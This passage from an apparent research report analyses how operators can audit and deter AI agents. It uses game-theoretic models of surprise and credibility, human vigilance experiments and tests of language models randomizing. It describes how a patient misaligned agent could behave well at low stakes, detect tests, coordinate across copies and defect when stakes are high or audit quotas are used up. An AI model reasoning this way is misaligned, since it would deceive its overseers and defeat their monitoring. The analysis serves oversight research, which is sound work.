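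Even without *ℓ*, an agent may not violate, because training may have given it no wish for what a violation would bring. In that case *g* is zero or negative and the agent needs no deterring. Agents with positive *g* are the concern, and their *ℓ* could be large or small. An agent with aims that extend beyond the current run loses its future opportunities if the operator shuts it down. Since many runs may use the same model, one detection could end the opportunities of all of them, a heavy loss to an agent that cares what the other runs achieve. But an agent that expects its developer to replace it next month anyway has little left to lose. The agent must also believe in the audits, because it acts on its own estimate of *qd*. How far people and language models respond to audit rates in practice is an empirical question.

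Operators who cannot measure *ℓ* would be unwise to rely on deterrence for their most sensitive runs. Even without deterrence, audits can stop a violation if they come in time, and they are worth running when *pdD* exceeds *c*. Limiting what any one run can do also helps, whatever the agent fears, because it reduces both the gain and the harm from a violation.

If an AI agent has anything to lose that matters to it, that is most likely the value of what it could still do later. This strengthens deterrence in ordinary runs, where the agent would gain little from a violation and risk a lot. It also gives the agent a reason to wait for a run where the gain outweighs everything it would lose.

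## Game theory: why a patient agent waits for high stakes

The deterrence condition left the loss from being caught, *ℓ*, unknown. Research on surprise in international politics offers a way to calculate it. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) observed that double agents, cracked codes, spies and new weapons all pose the same problem to whoever has them. Using one to surprise an opponent usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for an occasion that may matter more.

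Axelrod's answer is to wait until the stakes reach a threshold and then act. He illustrated this with a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player makes $7 by acting on every roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or more, but loses $3 by holding out for a six. Axelrod proved that a threshold rule is optimal in his model, though it need not be in a broader class of models.

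### The value of waiting

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attackers who know of a weakness in a target's computer system. In each period the attacker sees the current stakes, *s*, which are what an attack would gain now. The attacker doesn't know what the stakes will be later, only how often each level occurs. The other symbols are:

- *T*, the stakes threshold: the attacker acts when *s* is at least *T*. (This is separate from a monitor's threshold for raising an alarm.)
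- *G*(*T*), the average gain on the occasions when the attacker acts.
- *P*, persistence: the chance that the means of attack will still work next period if the attacker does not use it now.
- *S*, stealth: the chance that it will still work next period if the attacker does use it now.
- *w*, the discount factor: a gain next period is worth *w* times the same gain today.
- *V*, the value of the means of attack, counting all present and future gains.

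With probability Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) the attacker acts, gains *G*(*T*) on average, and is left with a future worth *wSV*. Otherwise the attacker waits and is left with a future worth *wPV*. Adding the two cases and solving for *V* gives:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. At that threshold, acting brings *s* + *wSV* and waiting brings *wPV*, so the attacker should act when

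*s* ≥ *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from acting, which is the added risk of losing the means of attack multiplied by what it would be worth next period. For an AI agent, the equivalent asset is the operator's trust. Suppose the agent loses that trust only if the operator catches a violation, which happens with probability *qd*, the audit rate times the detection probability. Then *P* is 1, *S* is 1 − *qd*, and the expected loss from acting is *qd* × *wV*. The agent's future opportunities, *wV*, replace the fine. One difference is that the attacker keeps the gain even when the attack reveals the method, as an agent would if the monitor reviewed its run only after the damage was done.

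Axelrod and Iliev worked through a die game with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose an unused means of attack always survives (*P* = 1) and using it destroys it half the time (*S* = 0.5). The table compares stakes that rise evenly from 1 to 6 with stakes that double from 1 to 32.

| Act on | Even stakes: *T* | *V* | Doubling stakes: *T* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every roll | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 19.1 |
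| Top five faces | 2 | 7.0 | 2 | 21.8 |
| Top four | 3 | 7.5 | 4 | 25.0 |
| Top three | 4 | **7.7** | 8 | 28.7 |
| Top two | 5 | 7.3 | 16 | **32.0** |
| Top face only | 6 | 5.7 | 32 | 30.5 |

With even stakes, the attacker does best by acting on a 4, 5 or 6, which is half of all rolls. At a threshold of 4, the numerator is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the denominator is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.325, which gives 7.7. With doubling stakes, the attacker should act only on 16 or 32, because acting reduces its expected future gains by 0.45 × 32 = 14.4, which is more than it would gain by acting on an 8. An observer would see no attack on two rolls out of three, and the attacks that did occur would be among the worst possible.

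Better detection makes this pattern more extreme. With doubling stakes, an attacker who has a one-in-ten chance of losing the means of attack each time they use it will act on any stakes of 8 or more, and can expect to attack ten times before losing it. An attacker who is certain to lose it after one attack waits for stakes of at least 32. The value to the attacker falls from 64 to 21, so better detection is still worth having. But the operator would see fewer violations, and the remaining ones would be larger.

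### When it pays to act early

An attacker has little reason to save something that will soon stop working. The next table keeps the discount factor at 0.9 and sets stealth at half of persistence, as Axelrod and Iliev did.

| Persistence | Best threshold, even stakes | Best threshold, doubling stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 16 |

At a persistence of 0.1, the attacker should act at once in both games, even on a roll worth only 1. Waiting would be better only if the highest stakes were much larger than 32.

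Constant stakes have the same effect. If *s* never changes and the attacker always acts, *V* is *s*/(1 − *wS*). The condition for acting then reduces to *wP* ≤ 1, which always holds. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals with stolen credit card details, whose stakes are much the same from month to month. They should use the details as soon and for as long as they can. Axelrod had earlier pointed out that if negotiators divide a withdrawal or disarmament agreement into stages with roughly equal stakes, neither side gains especially by breaking it at any one stage. Similarly, if an operator capped what any single run could do, an agent might still commit violations, but it would have no reason to delay them.

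Some of the real cases that Axelrod and Iliev discuss fit the model better than others. Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. A fix for any of them might have stopped it from working, so its makers had good reason to use it quickly, and apparently did. China controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, a group of materials needed in electronics, and could probably have waited years to use that power. Instead, it cut off exports in 2010 to make Japan release the captain of a fishing trawler. Japan gave way within days, and importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon. They estimated persistence and stealth after the event in each case, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it,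 but the Chinese case shows that capable actors do not always wait when they should.

### How an enemy earns trust

Axelrod's attacker hides a weapon or a source, while the economist Joel Sobel studied people who hide their motives. In his *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one person must decide whether to trust another who may be a friend or an enemy, and can tell which only from the other's actions. Someone who keeps giving accurate and valuable information becomes credible, so an enemy has a reason to be truthful for a time. Sobel described the situations in which the enemy then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

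Suppose an official receives two reports from an informant, first on a minor matter and then on a major one. The informant is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains 1 if the official believes a lie about the minor matter and 10 if the official believes a lie about the major one. The official never again believes an informant caught lying. If the official believes every informant with a clean record, an enemy will tell the truth about the minor matter and lie about the major one, because 10 is more than 1.

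A careful official would expect this. Suppose that believing a lie about the major matter does four times as much harm as believing the truth does good. The official should then act on the second report only if at least 80% sure that the informant is a friend. An official who starts out 95% sure will act on it anyway. Every enemy can therefore safely wait until the second report to lie, so a truthful first report gives the official no information about whether the informant is a friend.

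An official who initially puts the chance of a friend at 50% is harder to exploit. If every enemy waited, the official's estimate would still be 50% at the second report, which the official would then ignore, so enemies would gain nothing by waiting. If the official acts on the first report because so little depends on it, then in equilibrium three enemies in four lie about the minor matter. A truthful first report then raises the chance of a friend to exactly 80%, since 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The official believes the second report one time in ten, which leaves an enemy indifferent between a certain gain of 1 now and a one-in-ten chance of 10 later.

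Waiting therefore benefits an agent most when the other party already trusts it, or comes to trust it after a run of good behaviour. An operator who relaxes audits as the clean record grows is in the same position as the trusting official. Auditing high-stakes runs at the same rate regardless of the record removes much of the reward for waiting, so some agents that would otherwise have waited may act early, when less is at risk.

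People often build trust by starting with low stakes and raising them, but theorists disagree about how well this exposes untrustworthy partners. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other set the stakes together. In the best equilibria, the stakes start small and grow, and trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, reach nearly the opposite result for an adviser and a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. If the possible bias is large, the stakes also grow, but a biased decision-maker behaves well just often enough for its reputation to grow with them. With a bias of 1 on their scale, each period's stakes are four times the last. Over five periods, the first decision carries 0.3% of the total stakes and the final one 75%, when a biased decision-maker no longer has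 any future decisions to protect its reputation for.

Part of the difference is in what the players want. In the model of Atakan and colleagues, the adviser would rather keep working with a biased decision-maker than expose it at the start, because exposure ends all useful communication between them. A developer would much prefer to find out early whether its AI is misaligned.

The growth rate of the stakes also matters. For a violation that an agent can commit only once, waiting another period is worthwhile if the stakes grow by more than a factor of 1/(*wP*), or about 11% a period when *w* is 0.9 and *P* is 1. If both figures are close to 1, the agent gives up little by waiting and would wait for almost any growth. Axelrod's model assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether anyone has used the means of surprise. That assumption fails when developers give wider access to agents with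 good records, because good behaviour then brings the larger opportunity closer.

### What a clean record shows

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much an operator learns from good behaviour. Let a patient agent be one that would defect at high stakes and never at low ones. After a clean record in low-stakes runs:

odds of patient to harmless = prior odds × P(clean | patient)/P(clean | harmless)

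Both kinds of agent behave well in these runs, so the ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change, however many runs the record covers.

A clean record can seem reassuring because it is evidence against less patient kinds of harmful agent. Suppose an operator thinks a new agent is 98% likely to be harmless, 1% likely to be impulsive (it breaks a rule in one low-stakes run in a thousand) and 1% likely to be patient. Suppose also that checks catch 95% of violations. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the agent is impulsive has fallen below one in a million, while the chance that it is patient has risen slightly, to 1.01%. The total chance that the agent is harmful has fallen from 2% to about 1%, and more low-stakes runs will not reduce it further.

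In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) applied similar reasoning to tests before release. In their example, a company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses if no test reveals a defection. If a misaligned assistant would defect on a fixed 1% of tasks, passing every test lowers the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use, it passes every test, so the chance of misalignment stays at 50%.

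The tests become useful again when the assistant cannot tell them from real use. A misaligned assistant that gains nothing from complying does best by defecting on about one task in a thousand. It has a 37% chance of passing the tests, after which it would introduce about ten security flaws. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to 27%. Kovařík and colleagues' formula also implies that the assistant should never defect if complying in real use is worth even a thousandth of what defecting is worth.

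But they also consider an agent that can recognise real use only occasionally, from some sign that no test would contain. Such an agent can comply until the sign appears, so adding more tests achieves nothing. Very high stakes might be such a sign, since a developer can't easily put a billion dollars at risk in a test.

An operator learns more from a clean record when the stakes in it vary. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of being patient, and a patient agent is equally likely to wait for stakes of at least 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A long, well-audited clean record at stakes of up to 8 rules out the four lowest thresholds and reduces the chance that the agent is patient to about 0.34%. If it is patient, its threshold is 16 or 32.

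Evidence about how an agent behaves when stakes are high has to come from high-stakes runs, and these are scarce. If 1,000 of them pass with no violation and the audits miss nothing, an operator can be 95% confident that the violation rate in such runs is below about 0.3%. With $1 billion at risk in each run, a rate of 0.3% would still mean an expected loss of $3 million per run. Caution also limits the evidence. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user who either does a task herself or pays an AI agent to do it, and who learns about the agent only from the tasks she hands over. Similarly, a developer that sensibly keeps the most sensitive work away from its agents learns nothing directly about how they would behave in it.

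Axelrod and Iliev drew the same lesson for computer security and called it a mistake to judge one's vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod had warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He added that better means of observation may increase the potential for surprise.

### Whether the argument holds for AI agents

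None of this requires an AI agent to have desires or to plan in any deep sense. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a system only has to behave as if it reasoned strategically, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the pattern "last-mile betrayal" and lists it among the ways agents from different organisations could fail one another. But there are several reasons to doubt that AI agents would be patient in the way the models describe.

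Developers replace their models often. An agent that expects to be gone in a few months has low persistence, which favours early action. But persistence has to be measured against how often opportunities arise. Axelrod noted that if the risk to a means of surprise is constant per year, the risk per event is higher in peacetime, when events are rare. A single AI model may complete millions of runs in a month, so the risk per run can be low even if the model will soon be replaced.

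Suppose that one run in 10,000 is high-stakes, that defecting in it is worth 1,000 times as much as defecting in an ordinary run, and that any defection ends the model's use. Ignoring discounting, the formula shows that waiting is the better choice if the model expects a little over ten further runs before it is replaced.

Fast replacement also protects the operator because a model may be replaced before it meets a high-stakes run. In this example, a model that can expect 1,000 further runs has a 9% chance of meeting one. The chance is 50% if it can expect 10,000 runs and 99% if it can expect a million. Preventing defections this way gives the operator no early warning, because the record is equally clean whether the model was harmless or was replaced before a high-stakes run came. The protection is weaker if the next model has the same aims and the current one cares whether those aims succeed.

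An agent that knows when it will be replaced should accept lower stakes as that date approaches. Suppose the agent rolling the die with doubling stakes can defect only once and doesn't discount the future. With four or more rolls left, it should wait for a 32. With two or three left, it should accept a 16 or a 32, and on the last roll it should accept anything. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), every strategic player likewise defects in its final interaction. Developers who announce when they will retire a model would therefore do well to keep watching it closely to the end, when even small violations would be informative.

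Coordination is a more serious difficulty for a patient agent. Each run is usually a separate copy of the model, often with no memory of the others, and every copy would have to hold back. If a copy had a one-in-a-million chance of acting early in each low-stakes run, the chance of getting through ten million such runs without a violation would be about 1 in 22,000. Copies that cared only about their own run would have no reason to hold back, since they would gain nothing from waiting.

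Rivalry between copies would make patience harder still. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for software flaws, each flaw becomes less persistent because someone else may find it and sell it to the target. Its owner should therefore use it sooner. A copy that expected other copies to reveal the plan would also have reason to act sooner. In the die example, a fall in persistence from 1 to 0.5 lowers the threshold for doubling stakes from 16 to 4.

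Yet copies of one model may not need to communicate to act alike. They have the same training, so if one would conclude that a small gain isn't worth the risk, the others probably would too. Kovařík and colleagues model the agent this way, with a single policy that every copy follows. Shared training makes patience easier if the copies' aims extend beyond their own runs. Otherwise, violations should turn up early and often, and an ordinary monitor has a good chance of finding them.

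An agent may still defect even if one detection would expose every copy at once. That risk increases what it stands to lose, but in the die example, an agent sure to lose everything after one use still acted, and only waited longer to do so. A steady benefit from good standing, which Axelrod's model leaves out, could keep it from ever acting. If good standing were worth 4 a period to the agent and its discount factor were 0.9, defecting would mean giving up future benefits worth 36, so even a gain of 32 would not tempt it. At 3 a period, those benefits would be worth only 27, and the agent would defect for a gain of 32.

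One detection might not have this effect, either. Kovařík and colleagues note that well-meaning systems also make mistakes, so an evaluator may attribute deliberate harm to something else. Counting detections therefore understates the stealth of an agent whose small violations pass for errors.

The most hopeful objection is that a less able agent would give itself away before a more able one learned to wait, and so warn developers. Patience requires an agent to judge the stakes, the chance of detection and its own future reasonably well, and an agent that misjudged them would act too soon. This may well happen, but it depends on the earlier model having the same inclinations as the later one. The evidence from *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether agents cheat on tasks, is not encouraging, because older models cheated less than newer ones even when they found an opportunity.

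A warning also helps only if developers respond to more than the violation they found. If they retrain or withdraw every agent that breaks rules at low stakes, they remove the impulsive agents but keep the patient ones. In the earlier example, 1% of agents were impulsive and 1% were patient, so patient agents made up half of those likely to cause trouble before the 10,000 runs and nearly all of them afterwards.

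## Controlled experiments with people and language models

In the inspection games, the checker has a fixed detection probability and the violator calculates payoffs accurately. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer's detection probability partly depends on the base rate. Violators respond to penalties and rewards, though often differently from the equilibrium prediction.

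### Rare targets are easy to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published *Rare items often missed in visual searches* in *Nature*. Their volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The researchers suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" stop searching sooner and sooner, until they give up before they would have found the target.

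Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists studies that found it in searches for letters, road hazards, baggage threats and signs of disease in medical images. A 2013 experiment by Wolfe and other colleagues found it in newly trained airport screeners, so training does not remove it. It also appears when people watch for events over time. Carnegie Mellon University described simulations of video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

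The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 healthy, to a hospital practice's normal workload over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session of about three hours, where the share of cancers was 50%.

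The practice missed 30% of the inserted cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, the six readers missed 12% of the same cancers on average, and all six found seven of the fifteen that the clinic had missed. Prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and Wolfe's team point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But calling a healthy woman back for more tests has consequences in the clinic and none in the laboratory, and that alone could make clinical readers more reluctant to raise an alarm. Researchers can't isolate the effect of prevalence by raising it in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

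How often people spot a target depends on how common that kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these very rare items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, compared this to mammograms, where any particular sign of cancer is much rarer than cancer itself. Similarly, people who review AI agents may see minor rule-breaking every day and still be badly prepared to spot a rare, serious kind of violation.

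In the example of ten million runs, only about one alarm in 10,000 was real, which is rarer than any target in these experiments. If a reviewer missed 30% of the real cases, the chance of catching the defection would fall from 95% to about 67%. If the reviewer caught real cases only as often as the players caught very rare items, the chance would fall to about 26%.

Those figures may be too pessimistic for log review, because the participants all looked at pictures or video, often for a few seconds at a time, whereas someone reading an agent's log has a written account they can reread. An automatic monitor should be less prone to the effect, at least if it scores each run in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the ten thousand harmless runs before it. The experiments therefore apply mainly to the people who receive the alarms.

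### A stricter standard or a poorer search

A person may miss more targets because their criterion has shifted, so they require stronger evidence before reporting one. Raising a monitor's threshold has the same effect. A person may also miss more targets because they have lost sensitivity, which means they have become worse at telling targets from harmless items. An employer can correct a shifted criterion by asking staff to report weaker signs and accepting more false alarms, but lost sensitivity is harder to repair.

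A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, or "area under the curve", which is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen harmless item. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. David Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that the prevalence of disease did not significantly affect the AUC when radiologists read images in a laboratory. But when they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence, as would be expected if the readers had changed their criterion.

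*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) raised another challenge. Twenty young adults searched for tools among toys, fruit, clothing and birds, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures contained one. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. As targets became rarer, misses rose from 10% to 31% among people without that key, but only from 4% to 10% among those with it, which was not a statistically significant change. People had apparently seen many of the tools they "missed" but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit.

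The results for the group that couldn't correct its answers allow a rough test of which kind of error occurred. In the standard model of signal detection, the evidence from harmless pictures and from targets follows two bell curves of equal spread, and the observer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The miss rate and the false alarm rate together give the distance between the curves, which measures sensitivity, and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off, which is the bar in the threshold rule.

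| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed | False alarms | Distance between curves (standard deviations) | Bar for the likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.74 | 9 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.73 | 39 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.73 | 168 |

Under this model, sensitivity hardly changed, and the whole rise in misses came from a stricter threshold. The close match is partly luck, since the lowest false alarm rate represents only about six false alarms. Under the threshold rule, a fall in targets from 50% to 2% of pictures raises (1 − *p*)/*p* from 1 to 49, so an observer who weighs misses and false alarms the same way as before should raise the threshold 49-fold. These observers raised it about 19-fold.

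The low-prevalence effect is a reasonable habit as long as the harm from a miss stays the same. Evans and colleagues similarly say that it is usually wise to be slow to report very unlikely things. The habit becomes a mistake when the rare target is also more harmful to miss, because the person adjusts for its rarity but not for the harm. An operator who sets a threshold by frequency alone also fails to account for that harm.

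The mammogram results look more worrying, because they give some reason to think that clinical readers searched less well as well as applying a stricter standard. Radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. Under the same two-curve model, a stricter standard that reduced false alarms by that much would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but Evans's team observed 30%. The rest of the increase would come from lower sensitivity. This split is very uncertain because there were only fifty healthy cases, and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

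Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their finding, or the effect itself, would carry over to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. The breast-screening experiment six years later suggests that working slowly is not enough protection. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target when they could correct their answers. Letting people correct their answers is easy and seems to help with hasty errors, but it can't help with a target they never noticed.

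### Planting test targets

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of them. The effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, when the display was split in two, and when an eye tracker pointed out areas they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their overall performance but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Having two people search the same images produced mixed results.

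One change of instructions did remove the effect. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, even if they thought no target was there, and they often picked the real target when there was one. This method also flags an item in every harmless picture. When another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. An AI developer who asked reviewers to rank runs by suspicion would probably face the same problem when somebody had to decide which of the top-ranked runs to act on.

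Planting known targets in the work has done better. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners spot it, they immediately learn that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Authorities use the system mainly to train and assess staff, but planted images might also help screeners find real threats by making threats seem less rare.

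In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a short burst of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of the seven remedies they tested that raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. The burst may therefore just make people more willing to report a target, without making them better at telling whether one is there.

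Experiments by Becker and colleagues had mixed results. In the first, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. One group had a burst of 50 extra trials in the middle of the session, half with a target, and another had 50 extra targets scattered throughout. Both groups received feedback only on the extra trials. Both found more of the ordinary targets than they did without the extra trials, and false alarms stayed below about 2%, which suggests that sensitivity improved.

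In the second experiment, people looked for two targets, a T and an O. The improvement for each letter depended on how often the planted targets had been that letter. When every planted target was a T, people became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 people. Planting targets raised detection from 68% to about 76% because people looked first at the items that resembled the targets they had been shown most often. They inspected no more items before giving up. The benefit seems to come from people's impression of how common each target is, and the last experiment showed that feedback was not the main cause.

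The second experiment is the most important for AI oversight. A developer would find it easiest to plant examples of misbehaviour that it has already seen. Reviewers would then get better at finding those, but their attention might be no better directed towards an unfamiliar and much more serious violation. The 50 scattered targets also caused a large increase in the overall share of trials with a target, from 10% to 25%. A developer whose real cases are one in 10,000 alarms would need to plant a great many to create the same impression.

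Planting cases may not be the best use of a reviewer's time, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study of mammogram reading, found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. However, planting even a few cases works as a way to measure performance. The hundred planted mammograms were too few to make cancer seem common, but they revealed a miss rate that the hospital could not have learned from its ordinary records. Auditors of AI agents can use planted runs in the same way.

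### Inspection games in the laboratory

In experiments on inspection games, inspectors face an opponent instead of searching for a hidden tool. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Heiko Rauhut let participants steal money from one another and pay to inspect one another for theft. Game theory predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce inspection but not theft, a result known as the penalty paradox. Participants did inspect less when the penalty was heavier, but they also stole less, as common sense would suggest.

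Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines with bonuses in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014). Here the theory makes a sharper prediction, because the money passes between the two players and so changes the inspector's incentives. Suppose an inspection costs *c*, always detects a violation, and averts a loss of *D*. If the violator also pays a fine *F* to the inspector, the equilibrium violation rate is

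*p* = *c*/(*D* + *F*)

If instead the inspector pays a bonus *B* to anyone whom an inspection finds complying, inspecting becomes less attractive, and the rate is

*p* = (*c* + *B*)/(*D* + *B*)

With an inspection cost of 50 and an averted loss of 200, the theory predicts a violation rate of 25% when there is no fine or bonus. A fine of 50 should lower the rate to 20%, while a bonus of 50 for good conduct should raise it to 40%. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted.

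In both studies, people paid more attention to their own payoffs than an equilibrium player should. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had already found a stark example in 2001 using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side and the other wins if they choose different sides. They greatly increased one player's prize for one of that player's two winning outcomes. In equilibrium, that player should still choose each side half the time, because the opponent will expect the temptation and guard against it. But 96% of the people in that position chose the side with the larger prize.

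In these experiments, penalties seem to deter people more than the equilibrium suggests. However, the equilibrium violation rate in the inspection game, *c*/(*dD*), does not depend on the violator's gain, because the inspector audits more when there is more to gain. If violators respond directly to a larger gain and inspectors are slow to adjust, violations will be more common at high stakes than the formula predicts. The experiments don't test whether people will wait for a high-stakes opportunity, because participants play for small sums and none of the games offered a long series of minor opportunities followed by one worth far more than the rest combined.

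### Can language models randomize?

In an inspection game, an AI model could be either the agent that might break a rule or the auditor that decides which runs to check. In equilibrium, both must choose unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. It used three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). None of the commercial models was its maker's strongest.

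The first task was Goeree and Holt's game. The table lists Row's prize first and Column's second, where *u* is a base prize and *k* is a multiplier of 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

Row resembles a violator with one especially valuable target, and Column resembles the inspector who must guard it. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time regardless of *k*. Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*, so it should allow the big prize less often as the prize grows.

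When the models could reason before answering, all six favored Top, the choice with the large payoff, as Row. At a multiplier of 8 they chose it in 95% to 99.7% of replies, almost exactly like Goeree and Holt's human subjects. As Column, most of them played Left less often when the multiplier rose from 2 to 4, but hardly changed when it rose to 8. GPT-6 Luna kept adjusting, but it still played Left 23% of the time at a multiplier of 8, where the equilibrium is 12.5%. Against that, a Row player who always chose Top would earn 2.6*u* on average, about 40% more than in equilibrium. An auditor with the same weakness would give sensitive runs more attention than routine ones, but still not enough.

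The models' written reasoning shows that they knew the relevant game theory. Foster read a sample of replies, and in every one from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then chose a single action anyway. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The prompts did not tell the models to randomize or to maximize their earnings, and nobody paid them, so it is unclear how hard they were trying to win.

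A second task did not involve a game. Foster told each model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 10%, and the other letter otherwise. Each choice took place in a fresh conversation. With reasoning on, the models almost always chose the more likely letter. Gemma and Qwen did so in all 3,840 of their replies where the two probabilities were unequal. If a developer told such a model to audit one run in ten but gave it no source of random numbers, it might not audit any.

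Access to a random number generator fixed this. The next table gives each model's average error, in percentage points, over nine stated probabilities from 1% to 99%. Because the number of trials was limited, even perfect randomizing would give an error of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the others.

| Model | Error without random numbers | Error with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
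| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Models that could see their previous choices still did not choose randomly. When told to choose a letter with probability one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of its 48 sequences, whereas random choice would produce about 12 such sequences. An auditor that fills quotas this way has the same weakness as the inspector in Dresher's game, whose opponent can count the inspections. Once an agent had seen three audits in a batch of ten, it could be fairly sure that nobody would check the rest.

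In the game, the random numbers helped only the models that used them. Haiku drew one in nearly every decision and came close to equilibrium play. Gemma drew one in 98% of decisions at a multiplier of 2 but in only 7% at the higher multipliers, where the big prize was more tempting. Foster estimated that an opponent could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. He recommends that whoever delegates the decision should set the probabilities, where the right ones are known, as well as supply the random numbers. This is easy for audits, because ordinary software can select the runs at random and the language model need only examine them.

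A patient AI agent's copies would have to hold back from defecting without consulting one another. Foster's results suggest that copies of one model could do this, at least where one option clearly looks better to them. At the two higher multipliers, for 65 of the 72 versions of the prompt that put Gemma in Row's position, all 40 separate conversations ended in the same choice.

Uniform copies would also concentrate violations in particular situations. If models play nearly pure strategies, an equilibrium violation rate of one run in 19 million could mean that nearly every copy violates in one unusual situation and no copy does in almost all others. Repeating a test a thousand times would then reveal little more than running it once, so a developer would learn more from testing a thousand different situations. Small changes to a situation can also affect what a model does. Without reasoning,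 Qwen chose an action 29 percentage points less often when the action was labeled J rather than F.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A developer can't test a model in every situation it will meet. Even if 1,000 test queries produce no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 cases in ten million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) try to improve on such tests by measuring how close each query came to producing a violation.

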